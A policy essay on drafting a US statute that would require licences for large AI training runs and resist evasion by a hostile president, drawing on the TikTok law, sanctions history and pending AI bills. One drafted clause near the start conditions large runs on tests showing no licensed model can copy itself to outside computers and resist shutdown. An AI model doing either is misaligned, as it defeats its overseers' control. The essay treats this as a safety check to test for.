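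### Timing clauses for the licence statute

The licence statute should have no expiry date if its supporters can pass it without one. If they cannot, they should ask for ten years instead of four, and avoid an expiry date of 30 September, when a failed spending bill could cause the statute to lapse too. They could also limit Senate debate on a renewal resolution so that it would need only 51 votes, though the president could still veto it.

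A hostile board would refuse to lower the threshold, so Congress could write the reductions into the law:

"The maximum threshold is 10^26 operations. On 1 January each year it falls by half, until it reaches 10^24. The board may cancel a reduction by four votes, but not more than once in any three years."

After six years without cancellations, the maximum would be about 1.6 × 10^24. The clause would let the board cancel at most two of the six reductions, which would leave the maximum at about 6 × 10^24. Chinese officials could calculate both figures on the day the statute passed. If training methods improved faster than Congress expected, the maximum would fall too slowly. If they improved more slowly, the maximum would fall low enough to restrict harmless projects, and their owners would have a reason to lobby against the statute. The clause therefore needs a lower limit and some room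 for cancellation.

For the tightening trigger, silence should stop the largest projects:

"No one may begin a training run above ten times the threshold unless, within the past year, the board has published test results showing that no licensed model can copy itself to outside computers and resist being shut down. If the board cannot show this, such runs may not begin until it issues stricter safety conditions."

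Stopping the tests would therefore not help a hostile president. The president could still press the board for a favourable result, so the statute should require the board to publish its methods and let outside auditors repeat the tests. Smaller licensed runs could continue, which would reduce the pressure on Congress to waive the clause.

The release trigger is the easiest of the three to abuse. It could build on the 60-day exemption proposed earlier:

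"If the president finds that, since this Act took effect, an organisation in China has carried out a training run above the agreed limit, the president must report its date, place and estimated size to Congress. The board must then consider applications to train up to that size. After 60 days all such training must stop unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution permitting it. The president may not report the same run twice."

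The UN snapback made it easy to restore sanctions because its designers mainly feared that someone would protect a violator. Whoever drafts the licence statute must also guard against false accusations, so the limit returns if Congress does nothing. A president could still exaggerate or invent a Chinese training run and allow American developers up to 60 days of training. China would probably insist on a matching clause, under which that American training could free Chinese developers from their own limit. A two-week wait between the report and the first new licence would let Chinese officials answer the accusation before either side started training.

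## When a president does not carry out the law

A president may be able to escape the licence statute without a waiver, a trigger or a repeal by not enforcing it, as President Trump did with the TikTok law for a year.

### The TikTok law

TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell its American operations or lose access to the US market. The House passed the bill by 360 votes to 58 (Fortune, 2024), and the Senate approved it by 79 to 18 in a package of aid to Ukraine and Israel (WHYY, *Senate passes bill forcing TikTok's parent company to sell or face ban*, 2024).

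Congress aimed the penalties at the American companies that TikTok depended on. After 19 January 2025, the law barred app stores from distributing or updating the app and hosting companies from running it. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, so a company that hosted the app for all its US users risked up to $850 billion. The president could delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

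At first the threat of penalties worked without any action by the government. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores, and the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai cut it off. But Oracle and Akamai restored service within hours, after Trump, who would not take office until the next day, promised to protect them (Rozenshtein 2025, *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*).

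On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not use the 90-day extension, because no sale was under way and, as Brookings points out, he would have had to certify that one was. He issued four more orders over the following months.

### What the letters did

The orders did not fully protect the companies. The government usually has five years to seek civil penalties, so the next president, who takes office in January 2029, would have a year to sue over the first violations.

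Lawfare lists ten companies that the Justice Department wrote to in an attempt to remove that risk. In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple and Google that they had not violated the law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them (Justice Department, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, 2025). She also promised to defend her exclusive power to enforce the law if anyone else tried to enforce it. Apple and Google had already put TikTok back in their app stores in February, after an earlier letter.

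Bondi argued that shutting TikTok down would interfere with the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, answered that the Supreme Court has accepted such a claim only narrowly. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court held that Congress could not make the president issue passports that contradicted his position on the status of Jerusalem. Bondi's argument would apply even more easily to a limit on AI that was part of a bargain with China.

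The letters may not bind a later president. Courts have sometimes protected people after officials told them their conduct was legal, but rarely when officials merely promised not to prosecute. Bondi told the companies both, but Rozenshtein doubts that companies with excellent lawyers could show they reasonably believed Trump's assurances. Even so, the companies evidently worried less about a possible lawsuit years later than about losing TikTok's business or defying the president.

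In January 2026, a year after the deadline Congress had set for a sale, ByteDance transferred TikTok's American operations to a joint venture and kept 19.9 percent of it, just below the law's 20 percent limit. According to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026), critics say ByteDance still owns the algorithm that recommends videos and licenses it to the new company. The law forbids cooperation on that algorithm, but it also lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and he judged the terms of this one himself.

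### Other ways to avoid a law

**Waivers.** The Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995 required the State Department to open an embassy in Jerusalem by 31 May 1999 or lose access to half its budget for buildings abroad (Congressional Research Service, *Jerusalem*). But the president could suspend that penalty for six months at a time by finding that national security required it. Although the Act had passed the Senate by 93 votes to 5, Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama all used the waiver repeatedly. Trump used it too, even after he opened the embassy in May 2018, until his secretary of state announced in 2019 that no more waivers were necessary (Pompeo, 2019, *Determination Under the Jerusalem Embassy Act*). These presidents complied with the Act while defeating its purpose for about two decades. Licences can have the same effect, as the Russia sanctions showed.

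**Narrow readings.** A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal government devices if ByteDance, or "an entity owned by" ByteDance, develops or provides it. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that "owned" means having a controlling stake, so the ban no longer covered the app. The argument has some merit, since people do not usually say that a minority shareholder owns a company. Techdirt objected in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) that Congress had banned TikTok by name. The White House had let staff download the app before the opinion came out, and in August Vought (2026) withdrew the government's guidance on the ban in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

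The Defense Production Act lets a president order companies to put defence work first. It also protects them from penalties for obeying such an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A president could order a developer to train a model for the Pentagon, and the developer could claim this protection if accused of training without a licence. The licence statute should state that the protection does not cover unlicensed training.

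Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can ask Congress to cancel money it has provided, and may withhold that money for 45 days in the meantime. In August 2025 Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The fiscal year had less than 45 days left, so most of the money would expire before he had to release it. Aid groups sued, but the Supreme Court let him keep withholding $4 billion because it found that the 1974 Act probably barred their suit. Congress can also approve such a request without a filibuster, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to cancel about $9 billion. An AI regulator that depends on yearly funding could therefore lose it without 60 senators agreeing.

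Courts have stopped some of these cuts. In August 2026 appeals judges upheld an order against freezing $20 billion of clean-energy grants, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*. But the groups in that case had already been awarded their grants, whereas an AI regulator's budget would pay for inspectors, and nobody outside the agency would have a similar claim to the money. Staff are also vulnerable. In 2025 the Education Department set out to cut its workforce by about half, and the Supreme Court let the cuts go ahead while the lawsuits continued.

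### Why courts often do not help

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An agency cannot pursue every violation, and the justices thought it was better placed than a court to choose among them. Congress can make these decisions reviewable by giving the agency clear instructions on when to act. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its duties.

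A plaintiff must also have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Texas and Louisiana sued the Biden administration for arresting fewer immigrants than federal law required, and said this raised their costs. The law said officials "shall" make the arrests, but in *United States v. Texas* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the states lacked standing. The majority reasoned that people normally have no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes somebody else. It suggested the answer might differ if Congress had authorised the suit or if an administration had wholly abandoned enforcement.

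A lawsuit over the TikTok law is now testing these rules. The law required the attorney general to investigate violations, and in March 2026 two software engineers sued because she had not. They own shares in Meta and Google's parent company, which compete with TikTok, and say that the sale cost them money. Later, a former ByteDance employee who had lost his job joined them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argues that shareholders cannot sue over a company's losses, that these losses are speculative anyway, and that the plaintiffs missed a 90-day deadline. In July the appeals court left those arguments to the judges who will hear the whole case, and it had not ruled by mid-November.

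### Giving enforcement to other people

Congress can reduce its dependence on the attorney general by letting injured companies sue those who break the law. Private plaintiffs already bring most federal antitrust cases, and a company that wins can collect three times its losses. A president cannot drop these cases or forgive the damages, because the claim belongs to the company. Private suits would also help when a president interprets the law too narrowly, because a judge in a case between two developers could reject the president's definition of a training run.

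But Congress cannot give this right to everyone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need a concrete injury even when a statute lets them sue. Environmental groups can often meet this test. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), it was enough that neighbours had stopped swimming and fishing in a river because a company was discharging mercury into it. Someone who fears that an AI model will cause a disaster would find the test much harder to meet. Congress could instead let ordinary citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the penalties, as it does for fraud against the government. But the Justice Department can take over and dismiss those cases, and *Slaughter* gives defendants a new argument that only the president's subordinates may seek penalties for the public.

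State attorneys general are a better choice. Congress already lets them enforce several federal laws, including the children's online privacy law of 1998, and a president cannot dismiss them. In his TikTok orders, Trump called enforcement by states an "encroachment" on his powers, partly because Congress had given that job only to the US attorney general (Federal Register (2025)). The licence statute could remove that reason by authorising states to enforce it, but they could still decline, because Congress may not compel state officials to enforce federal law.

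The other remedies mostly support these lawsuits:

- **Duties on third parties.** The statute could forbid cloud companies to provide computing for an unlicensed training run. The TikTok case shows that such companies obey quickly when they fear penalties, and stop obeying when the only official who can impose them promises not to. They should therefore be liable to states and injured companies too. This would not restrain a developer that owns its data centres.
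- **Lasting liability.** Congress could allow ten years to sue, so that claims outlast a two-term president. It cannot stop a president from pardoning crimes, but a pardon does not cancel damages owed to a private company. Court orders are also hard to undo. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that a judge refused to end a 2019 settlement on children's data merely because the Justice Department asked.
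- **Public reporting.** Plaintiffs need evidence, so data centres should publish the size of large training runs themselves instead of reporting only to the government. A president may not keep records willingly. In October 2026 appeals judges sharply questioned the White House's attempt to set aside the law on presidential records, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.
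- **Inspectors general.** These officials investigate their own agencies and report to Congress, but they cannot order anyone to enforce a law. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without the notice that Congress required. A judge found this illegal but did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

### Military and intelligence work

Congress can refuse to pay for a military programme, as it did with nuclear tests. It has less control over how a president commands troops or gathers intelligence, and secrecy makes violations hard to detect or challenge.

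After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to monitor some Americans' international communications without court orders. A 1978 law required those orders, made unauthorised surveillance a crime and let victims sue. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president in this way during a war. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005. One group of plaintiffs lost because they could not prove that the agency had monitored them. Customers also sued the telephone companies that had helped, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity. Neither the right to sue nor the duties that the 1978 law placed on third parties stopped the programme.

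A secret training run by the Pentagon would raise the same difficulties. The licence statute could require the agency and the company supplying the computing power to report the run separately to the intelligence committees of both chambers. Members could then cut the programme's funding, but they could not show the reports to Chinese officials.

### Who could sue over unlicensed training

Suppose a new president announces that the government will not enforce the licence statute, and the attorney general writes to tell every large developer that unlicensed training is legal.

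| Possible plaintiff | If only the attorney general can enforce the statute | If states and injured companies can also sue developers |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen who fears a disaster | No | Probably not |
| A developer that obeyed the limit | Perhaps, by suing the government for abandoning its duty | Yes, if it lost business to an unlicensed model |
| A state | Probably not | Probably |
| A member of Congress | No | No |

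A rival developer would have the clearest injury but might not want to sue. It could start its own unlicensed run instead, relying on the same letter. In the TikTok case, two shareholders went to court, while Google was among the companies the letters protected. States have no models to train, so they are more likely to use the right. The clause could read:

"Any state, and any company that loses business to a model trained in breach of this Act, may sue the developer and anyone who knowingly supplied the computing power. The court may stop the training, forbid use of the model and award the company three times its loss. No promise or opinion by a federal official prevents such a suit."

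A developer could still say it was unfair to have to pay damages for conduct the attorney general had called legal. That objection is much weaker against an order to stop training, which applies only to what the developer does next. The clause should therefore let a judge issue that order within days. The engineers' lawsuit over TikTok had gone eight months without a ruling, and a developer could finish a large training run in that time.

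## What binding costs in flexibility

The devices that stop a hostile president from escaping the licence statute also hinder a president who has learned something that gives good reason to change the limit. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how far a successor's aims are likely to diverge from the enacting government's and how much the facts are likely to change.

### A simple model

Suppose a number measures how strict the limit is, and each year's events determine the right number. The best advance guess is zero, and the right number varies around it with standard deviation s (variance s²). A later government sees the events but prefers a limit b points looser than the right one. The harm from a wrong limit is the square of the error, so a two-point error is four times as bad as a one-point error.

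A successor who is free to choose responds to events but always sets the limit b points too loose, for a loss of b². A rigid rule keeps the limit at zero whatever happens, for an average loss of s². Binding is therefore better when b² is greater than s².

If b = 2 and s = 1, leaving the successor free produces a loss of 4 and a rigid rule produces a loss of 1, so Congress should bind. If s rises to 3, the loss from the rigid rule rises to 9, and Congress should leave the successor free even though the successor's aims are as far off as before.

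A fixed limit on AI is too loose whenever AI turns out to be more dangerous than Congress expected. If surprises are equally likely in both directions, the free successor therefore still does better in the second example, no matter how much weight one gives to the harm from limits that are too loose. A supporter of binding might argue that a loose limit is much worse than a strict one because nobody can undo a disaster, but that is mainly a reason to start with a stricter limit.

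### A cautious official and a costly way out

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, found that society can gain from a middle course between freedom and a rigid rule, which is to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. Such a banker keeps inflation lower but lets employment swing too much when a large shock hits the economy, so the ideal banker gives inflation a large but limited extra weight. The equivalent for AI would be a board whose members are more cautious than the public but would still license a training run if the evidence were good enough.

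In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann modeled an escape clause that lets the government override the cautious central banker, though doing so hurts the government politically. In her model, the government leaves the banker alone in ordinary times, but in extreme times the banker gives way, knowing that the government would otherwise step in.

The example with s = 3 can include an escape clause. Suppose the right number is zero in three years out of four. In the fourth, it is six points stricter or six points looser, equally often. The successor still wants a limit two points looser than the right number. Overriding the fixed limit is worth 4 to the successor in an ordinary year, 16 when the limit should be stricter, and 64 when it should be looser.

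| Political cost of overriding | When the successor overrides | Average cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Always | 4 |
| 4 to 16 | Only when the right limit has changed | 1 |
| 16 to 64 | Only when the limit should be looser | 5 |
| Above 64 | Never | 9 |

A political cost between 4 and 16 gives the best result. The table leaves out the political cost itself, but a cost of 8 would add only 2 to the average.

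When the barrier to changing the limit is between 16 and 64, the average loss from errors is 5, compared with 4 when the successor is left free. The successor gains more from loosening the limit than from tightening it, so a barrier that is equally high in both directions can block a necessary tightening but still allow the loosening. This supports the earlier design for the licensing board, which needs four votes to raise the threshold and three to lower it.

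Nobody can precisely set the political penalty for overriding an institution. Lohmann wrote in a later article that Rogoff had in effect assumed an infinite penalty for overriding a monetary institution, and that Posen, the sceptic about central bank laws, had assumed none. She thought some breaches destroy an institution's credibility while others pass almost unnoticed. *Slaughter* lowered the penalty for overriding an AI board, since a president no longer needs cause to dismiss its members. Senators, voters and foreign governments impose whatever penalty remains.

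### Jackson-Vanik

In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment in response to Soviet restrictions on Jewish emigration. It denied normal tariffs and US government credit to most communist countries if they stopped their citizens from leaving. The president could waive the condition for a year at a time, or certify twice a year that a country fully complied.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia let people emigrate. The Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013) says that Russia received normal tariffs under a waiver from June 1992 and under the compliance provision from September 1994, with almost no opposition in Congress. Yet Congress kept the Jackson-Vanik amendment in force for Russia until December 2012, by which time it had released Kyrgyzstan, Georgia, Armenia and Ukraine. Even Russia's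 chief rabbi had asked President George W. Bush for its repeal, according to the Heritage Foundation's *After WTO Membership*.

The escape clauses had removed most of the economic harm, and The Moscow Times (2012) called the amendment's impact more symbolic than practical. That changed when Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in August 2012. WTO members must give each other normal tariffs without conditions, which American law did not allow for Russia. The United States therefore had to opt out of applying WTO rules to its trade with Russia, and American exporters risked missing concessions that Russia made to other members. In the Congressional Record (2012), one senator complained that Chinese medical equipment makers would benefit from lower Russian tariffs while their American competitors would not.

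Congress then repealed the condition for Russia by 365 votes to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate. Given those majorities, the condition had probably lasted more because repeal wasn't urgent than because members supported the amendment. The same law also imposed sanctions over the imprisonment and death of the Russian lawyer Sergei Magnitsky.

A limit on AI could similarly outlast the danger that justified it. But developers would lobby against an outdated limit much harder than anyone lobbied for Russia, so 18 years of neglect is unlikely. A yearly waiver would reduce the harm from delay, but a president who opposed the limit could also use it while the danger remained.

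### When a president cannot promise relief

Sanctions give their target a reason to change course only if the target expects them to end afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the Kremlin remembers Jackson-Vanik "only too well" and does not want a temporary freeze of today's sanctions. Brookings' *Trump, Russia and sanctions* warned in 2017, while Congress was considering the Russia sanctions law, that Moscow would have less incentive to comply if it believed the sanctions would stay for years afterwards. Lawfare adds that a rigid mandate prevents a president from using a possible policy change as leverage in negotiations.

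Supporters of locked sanctions worry more about a president who lifts them in return for too little. In April 2025, when Trump was pressing Ukraine to accept large concessions to Russia, FDD argued that Congress could use its review power to push the talks towards a durable peace. A president who needs votes in Congress can also truthfully tell the other side that Congress will reject a weak offer. Moscow may also value relief more if Congress has approved it, since approval shows that support for the deal extends beyond one president.

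The same dispute preceded the Iran nuclear deal. The National Iranian American Council (NIAC), which favoured a deal, pointed out in *Will US Sanctions Scuttle a Nuclear Deal With Iran?* that Obama could offer only temporary sanctions waivers, which his successors might not renew. NIAC expected Iran to answer limited and reversible relief with concessions of the same kind. But PBS reported that Adam Szubin, an Obama Treasury official, told the House that Congress should wait years before ending its sanctions, so that the United States would keep its leverage over Tehran.

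Both predictions came true. The United States kept its leverage, but Trump used it against Iran in 2018, while Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, and Iran then reversed its concessions. The problem has since returned. A memorandum of June 2026 gave the two countries 60 days to reach a final agreement. According to Legis1, they missed the deadline of 17 August, and the president still cannot lift several statutory sanctions alone. This doesn't show that the statutes caused the two countries to miss the deadline.

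In a bargain on AI, the American promise to China is stronger if the president cannot lift the limit on American training, but weaker if the president cannot lift penalties on China. Congress is about to impose the second kind of restriction by banning sales of Blackwell chips to China. While that ban lasts, a president would have to ask Congress before offering those chips in return for a Chinese limit on training.

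### Three promises that pull apart

A mutual limit would require the United States to promise China three things, and the measures that make one promise believable weaken the others.

| Promise | What makes it believable | Problem for the other promises |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | The president cannot lift it alone | The United States is slow to retaliate or to relax the limit |
| Retaliate if China cheats | The president can act within days | A false accusation offers a way out of the limit |
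| Relax the limit if the facts change | Somebody can act on new evidence | A biased official can exaggerate the evidence |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that an international restraint needs credible deterrence, and that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. This argument fits the president who made the bargain better than it fits a successor. A successor who disliked the limit would gladly retaliate by resuming large training runs, while one who believed in it might hesitate, because the limit was supposed to prevent a renewed race.

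The first response to cheating should therefore leave the training limit in place. The president could have wide power to impose sanctions on China or cut off its chip supply, and equal power to lift those penalties once China complied. The 60-day release clause would remain available as a fallback.

Relaxing the limit because of new evidence needs more care, since a later government may be unable to undo the result. Barnett explains that developers normally make many copies of a model during training, and that nobody can yet prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. If the United States and China relaxed the limit and regretted it a year later, they could restore it, but they couldn't be sure of removing every copy of the models trained in the meantime. An approval requirement is a reasonable safeguard because the government will rarely need to respond within days to evidence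 about the general danger of AI, as it might to evidence of Chinese cheating.

### Whether binding is undemocratic

Opponents of lock-in can object that it lets today's majority bind future ones. Voters in 2032 will know far more about AI than Congress does now. They might elect a president and both chambers on a promise to end the limit, and 41 senators could still block the repeal. Senators from the 21 smallest states, which have about 11 percent of the 50 states' population, would be enough to block it.

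The same obstacle protects every federal statute, and a broad enough majority can still repeal this one. Supporters can use this point to defend the basic prohibition, but it does not justify extra obstacles such as the four-vote rule on the board.

A government can also bind its successors by setting no limits on AI. Barnett classifies the development and release of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. A later Congress can repeal a limit, so limits leave future voters a choice they may lose if such a model is released.

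But delay can do permanent harm too. If a limit holds up a medical discovery by five years, some patients will die waiting for it. The reply is stronger for a narrow limit on the training runs most likely to cause irreversible damage than for a broad one. It also supports obstacles that make a later majority review the evidence over obstacles that let a minority block change indefinitely. Congress could, for instance, guarantee a simple-majority Senate vote on relaxing the limit after a public report on the risks, though China would then have to accept a weaker promise that the limit would last.

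### How fast a compute threshold goes stale

For most policies s is guesswork, but researchers have tried to measure how quickly developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. The estimates Barnett cites put the yearly fall in required compute at between threefold and 60-fold. The top of that range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to advanced AI development. The paper found a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly fall among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the method of averaging. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

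| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that matches today's 10^26 after two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 1.2 years |

The earlier examples assumed that the compute needed halves every year, which is the bottom of Epoch's range. The clause that halves the maximum threshold every January would take seven years to reach 10^24. At Epoch's best guess, developers could use that much compute to match today's 10^26 models after only two years.

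Epoch has little data and says its estimate could easily change. It also thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, some of which larger models produce, and from methods that help most in very large runs. A limit that kept training runs small would reduce the gains from both, so the threshold would probably become outdated more slowly under the licence statute than these figures suggest.

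A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 operations. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. They also tried a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That could work for a reporting rule, but it would work badly for a limit, because each record-breaking licensed run would raise the threshold for everyone else.

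Officials who have the power to update a threshold may not use it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That figure dates from 2023, and EU officials can change it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the European Commission had not committed to one.

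Even an up-to-date threshold for training compute misses some progress. Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering. Their scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with six for other models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it compared places any duty on inference, the computing a model does when people use it. Barnett hopes that dangerous amounts of inference will need large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching.

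In the model, if Congress writes the expected fall into a schedule, s includes only the unexpected part. Suppose the schedule cuts the threshold tenfold each year, and the true rate lies somewhere in Epoch's range. The threshold could then be five times too high or too low after one year, and 25 times after two. Suppose also that a hostile successor would set it ten times too high. If each factor of ten counts as one point, b is 1, and s is about 0.55 after one year and 1.1 after two. Binding is worthwhile after one year, because b² is 1 and s² is only 0.3, but not after two, when s² is 1.2.

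On these rough numbers, Congress should lock the schedule for a little less than two years at a time, then let the board reset it from new measurements. The board would need four votes to slow the cuts and three to speed them up. If the likely successor would set the threshold a hundred times too high, locking it for more than three years would still be worthwhile. The licence requirement itself can stay fixed for much longer, because it does not depend on how much compute a dangerous model takes.

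## Testing the AI bills before Congress

None of the main AI safety bills of 2025 and 2026 would require a licence before a large training run. Several would put lighter duties on the same developers. Six questions help to predict whether those duties would survive a president who opposed them:

1. Who can relax the limit?
2. What happens if Congress, or the responsible official, does nothing?
3. Who runs the scheme, and can the president dismiss them?
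4. Who can enforce it if the president will not?
5. When does it expire?
6. What would repeal take?

If any of the three bills in the table below became law, Congress could repeal it with an ordinary Act, which normally takes a House majority, 60 senators and the president's signature.

### What the bills would require

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But a developer that complied could release its model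 no matter how badly it did in the tests.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft, in June 2026. Developers would have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed private auditors. In return, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. It was a compromise between Obernolte, who had supported the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Trahan, who had wanted more oversight.

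In July the two introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as one part of the earlier draft. It also starts at 10^26 operations, and it counts later rounds of training towards the total, which settles a dispute that the words "training run" would leave open. The duties grow with the developer's size:

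- **Any developer above the threshold** must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **A large developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan.
- **A very large developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also let a licensed auditor judge whether the plan is good enough.

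| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can relax it | The energy secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress must approve it | The Commerce Department, through detailed rules | A Commerce Department official can raise the thresholds alone |
| If Congress does nothing | The programme ends after seven years | States regain their powers after three years | The duties and the override of state law both continue |
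| Who runs it | The energy secretary | A director whom the Commerce Department appoints | An under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints |
| Who else can enforce it | Nobody named | State attorneys general | State attorneys general, except for emergency orders |
| State laws | No override | Overrides laws on developing AI models | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports |

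### Who could move the threshold

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill contains a true approval requirement. The energy secretary may propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the old one stays until Congress enacts a joint resolution approving the change. A hostile secretary therefore could not raise the threshold alone, but neither could a cautious one lower it, and the bill does not guarantee a quick vote. If Epoch AI's best guess about training efficiency is right, the threshold would be badly out of date long before the programme ended.

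Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This is the reverse of the licensing board proposed earlier, which would need more votes to loosen the limit than to tighten it. The bill directs the official to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take account of more efficient training methods. Those methods would often be a reason to lower the threshold, which the bill does not allow.

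The bill does at least delay any increase until 180 days after publication, which would give foreign governments notice. A court could also strike down an increase that ignored the bill's criteria, if someone had standing to sue. Congress could fix the main defect by allowing decreases as well as increases and writing a maximum into the statute.

### What happens when officials do nothing

The FRONTIER Act's strictest duty requires very large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the date on which the under secretary first licenses one that can take the work. A president who disliked this duty might never have to repeal it, because the year doesn't begin until the under secretary licenses such an auditor. The earlier draft set a firmer deadline. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor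 within a year of enactment, even though none might have been available.

The chip-export bill avoids this problem by making the Commerce Department refuse licences until it has done its own work. The FRONTIER Act could copy that:

"From 18 months after this Act becomes law, no very large developer may begin training a frontier model unless a licensed auditor has assessed it within the past year."

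Developers would then press the administration to license auditors.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is ambiguous on the same point. A developer must "participate in the program" before releasing a system, but could not do so if the energy secretary never set the programme up, or once the seven years were over. Read literally, the bill would then ban every release above the threshold. A court would more likely conclude that the duty had lapsed, since Congress is unlikely to have intended such a ban.

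The programme would also start late in a model's life. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a first step but criticises it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and could consider options including licensing and even nationalisation. Congress would not have to vote on the recommendation.

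### Emergency orders

The power in the FRONTIER Act that comes closest to a restraint belongs to the commerce secretary, who could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The procedure has these steps:

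1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer may ask for a hearing.
2. After a written finding, the secretary may issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. The developer can challenge it in federal court, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.
3. The secretary may renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

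Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for ten years. But the default favours the developer, because a final order lapses unless it is renewed. If a secretary issued one on 19 January 2029, the day before the next president takes office, the pause would end on 19 April if the new secretary did nothing.

The same part of the bill would make it harder for a future president to restrict a model. It forbids the president and every federal agency from doing so because of imminent catastrophic risk, except as it provides. The sponsors had a recent example to consider. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recounts that on 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock, a lawyer who works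 on AI safety, thought the government had improvised, relied on doubtful legal authority and given the company no due process.

A fixed procedure would protect companies from such surprises, but it would also require a president who wanted a longer pause to get a new Act of Congress. A president who limited training as part of a bargain with China could argue that the reason was China's promise, not an imminent risk, but developers would dispute that in court. Because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, the commerce secretary probably could not use an emergency order against a Pentagon project.

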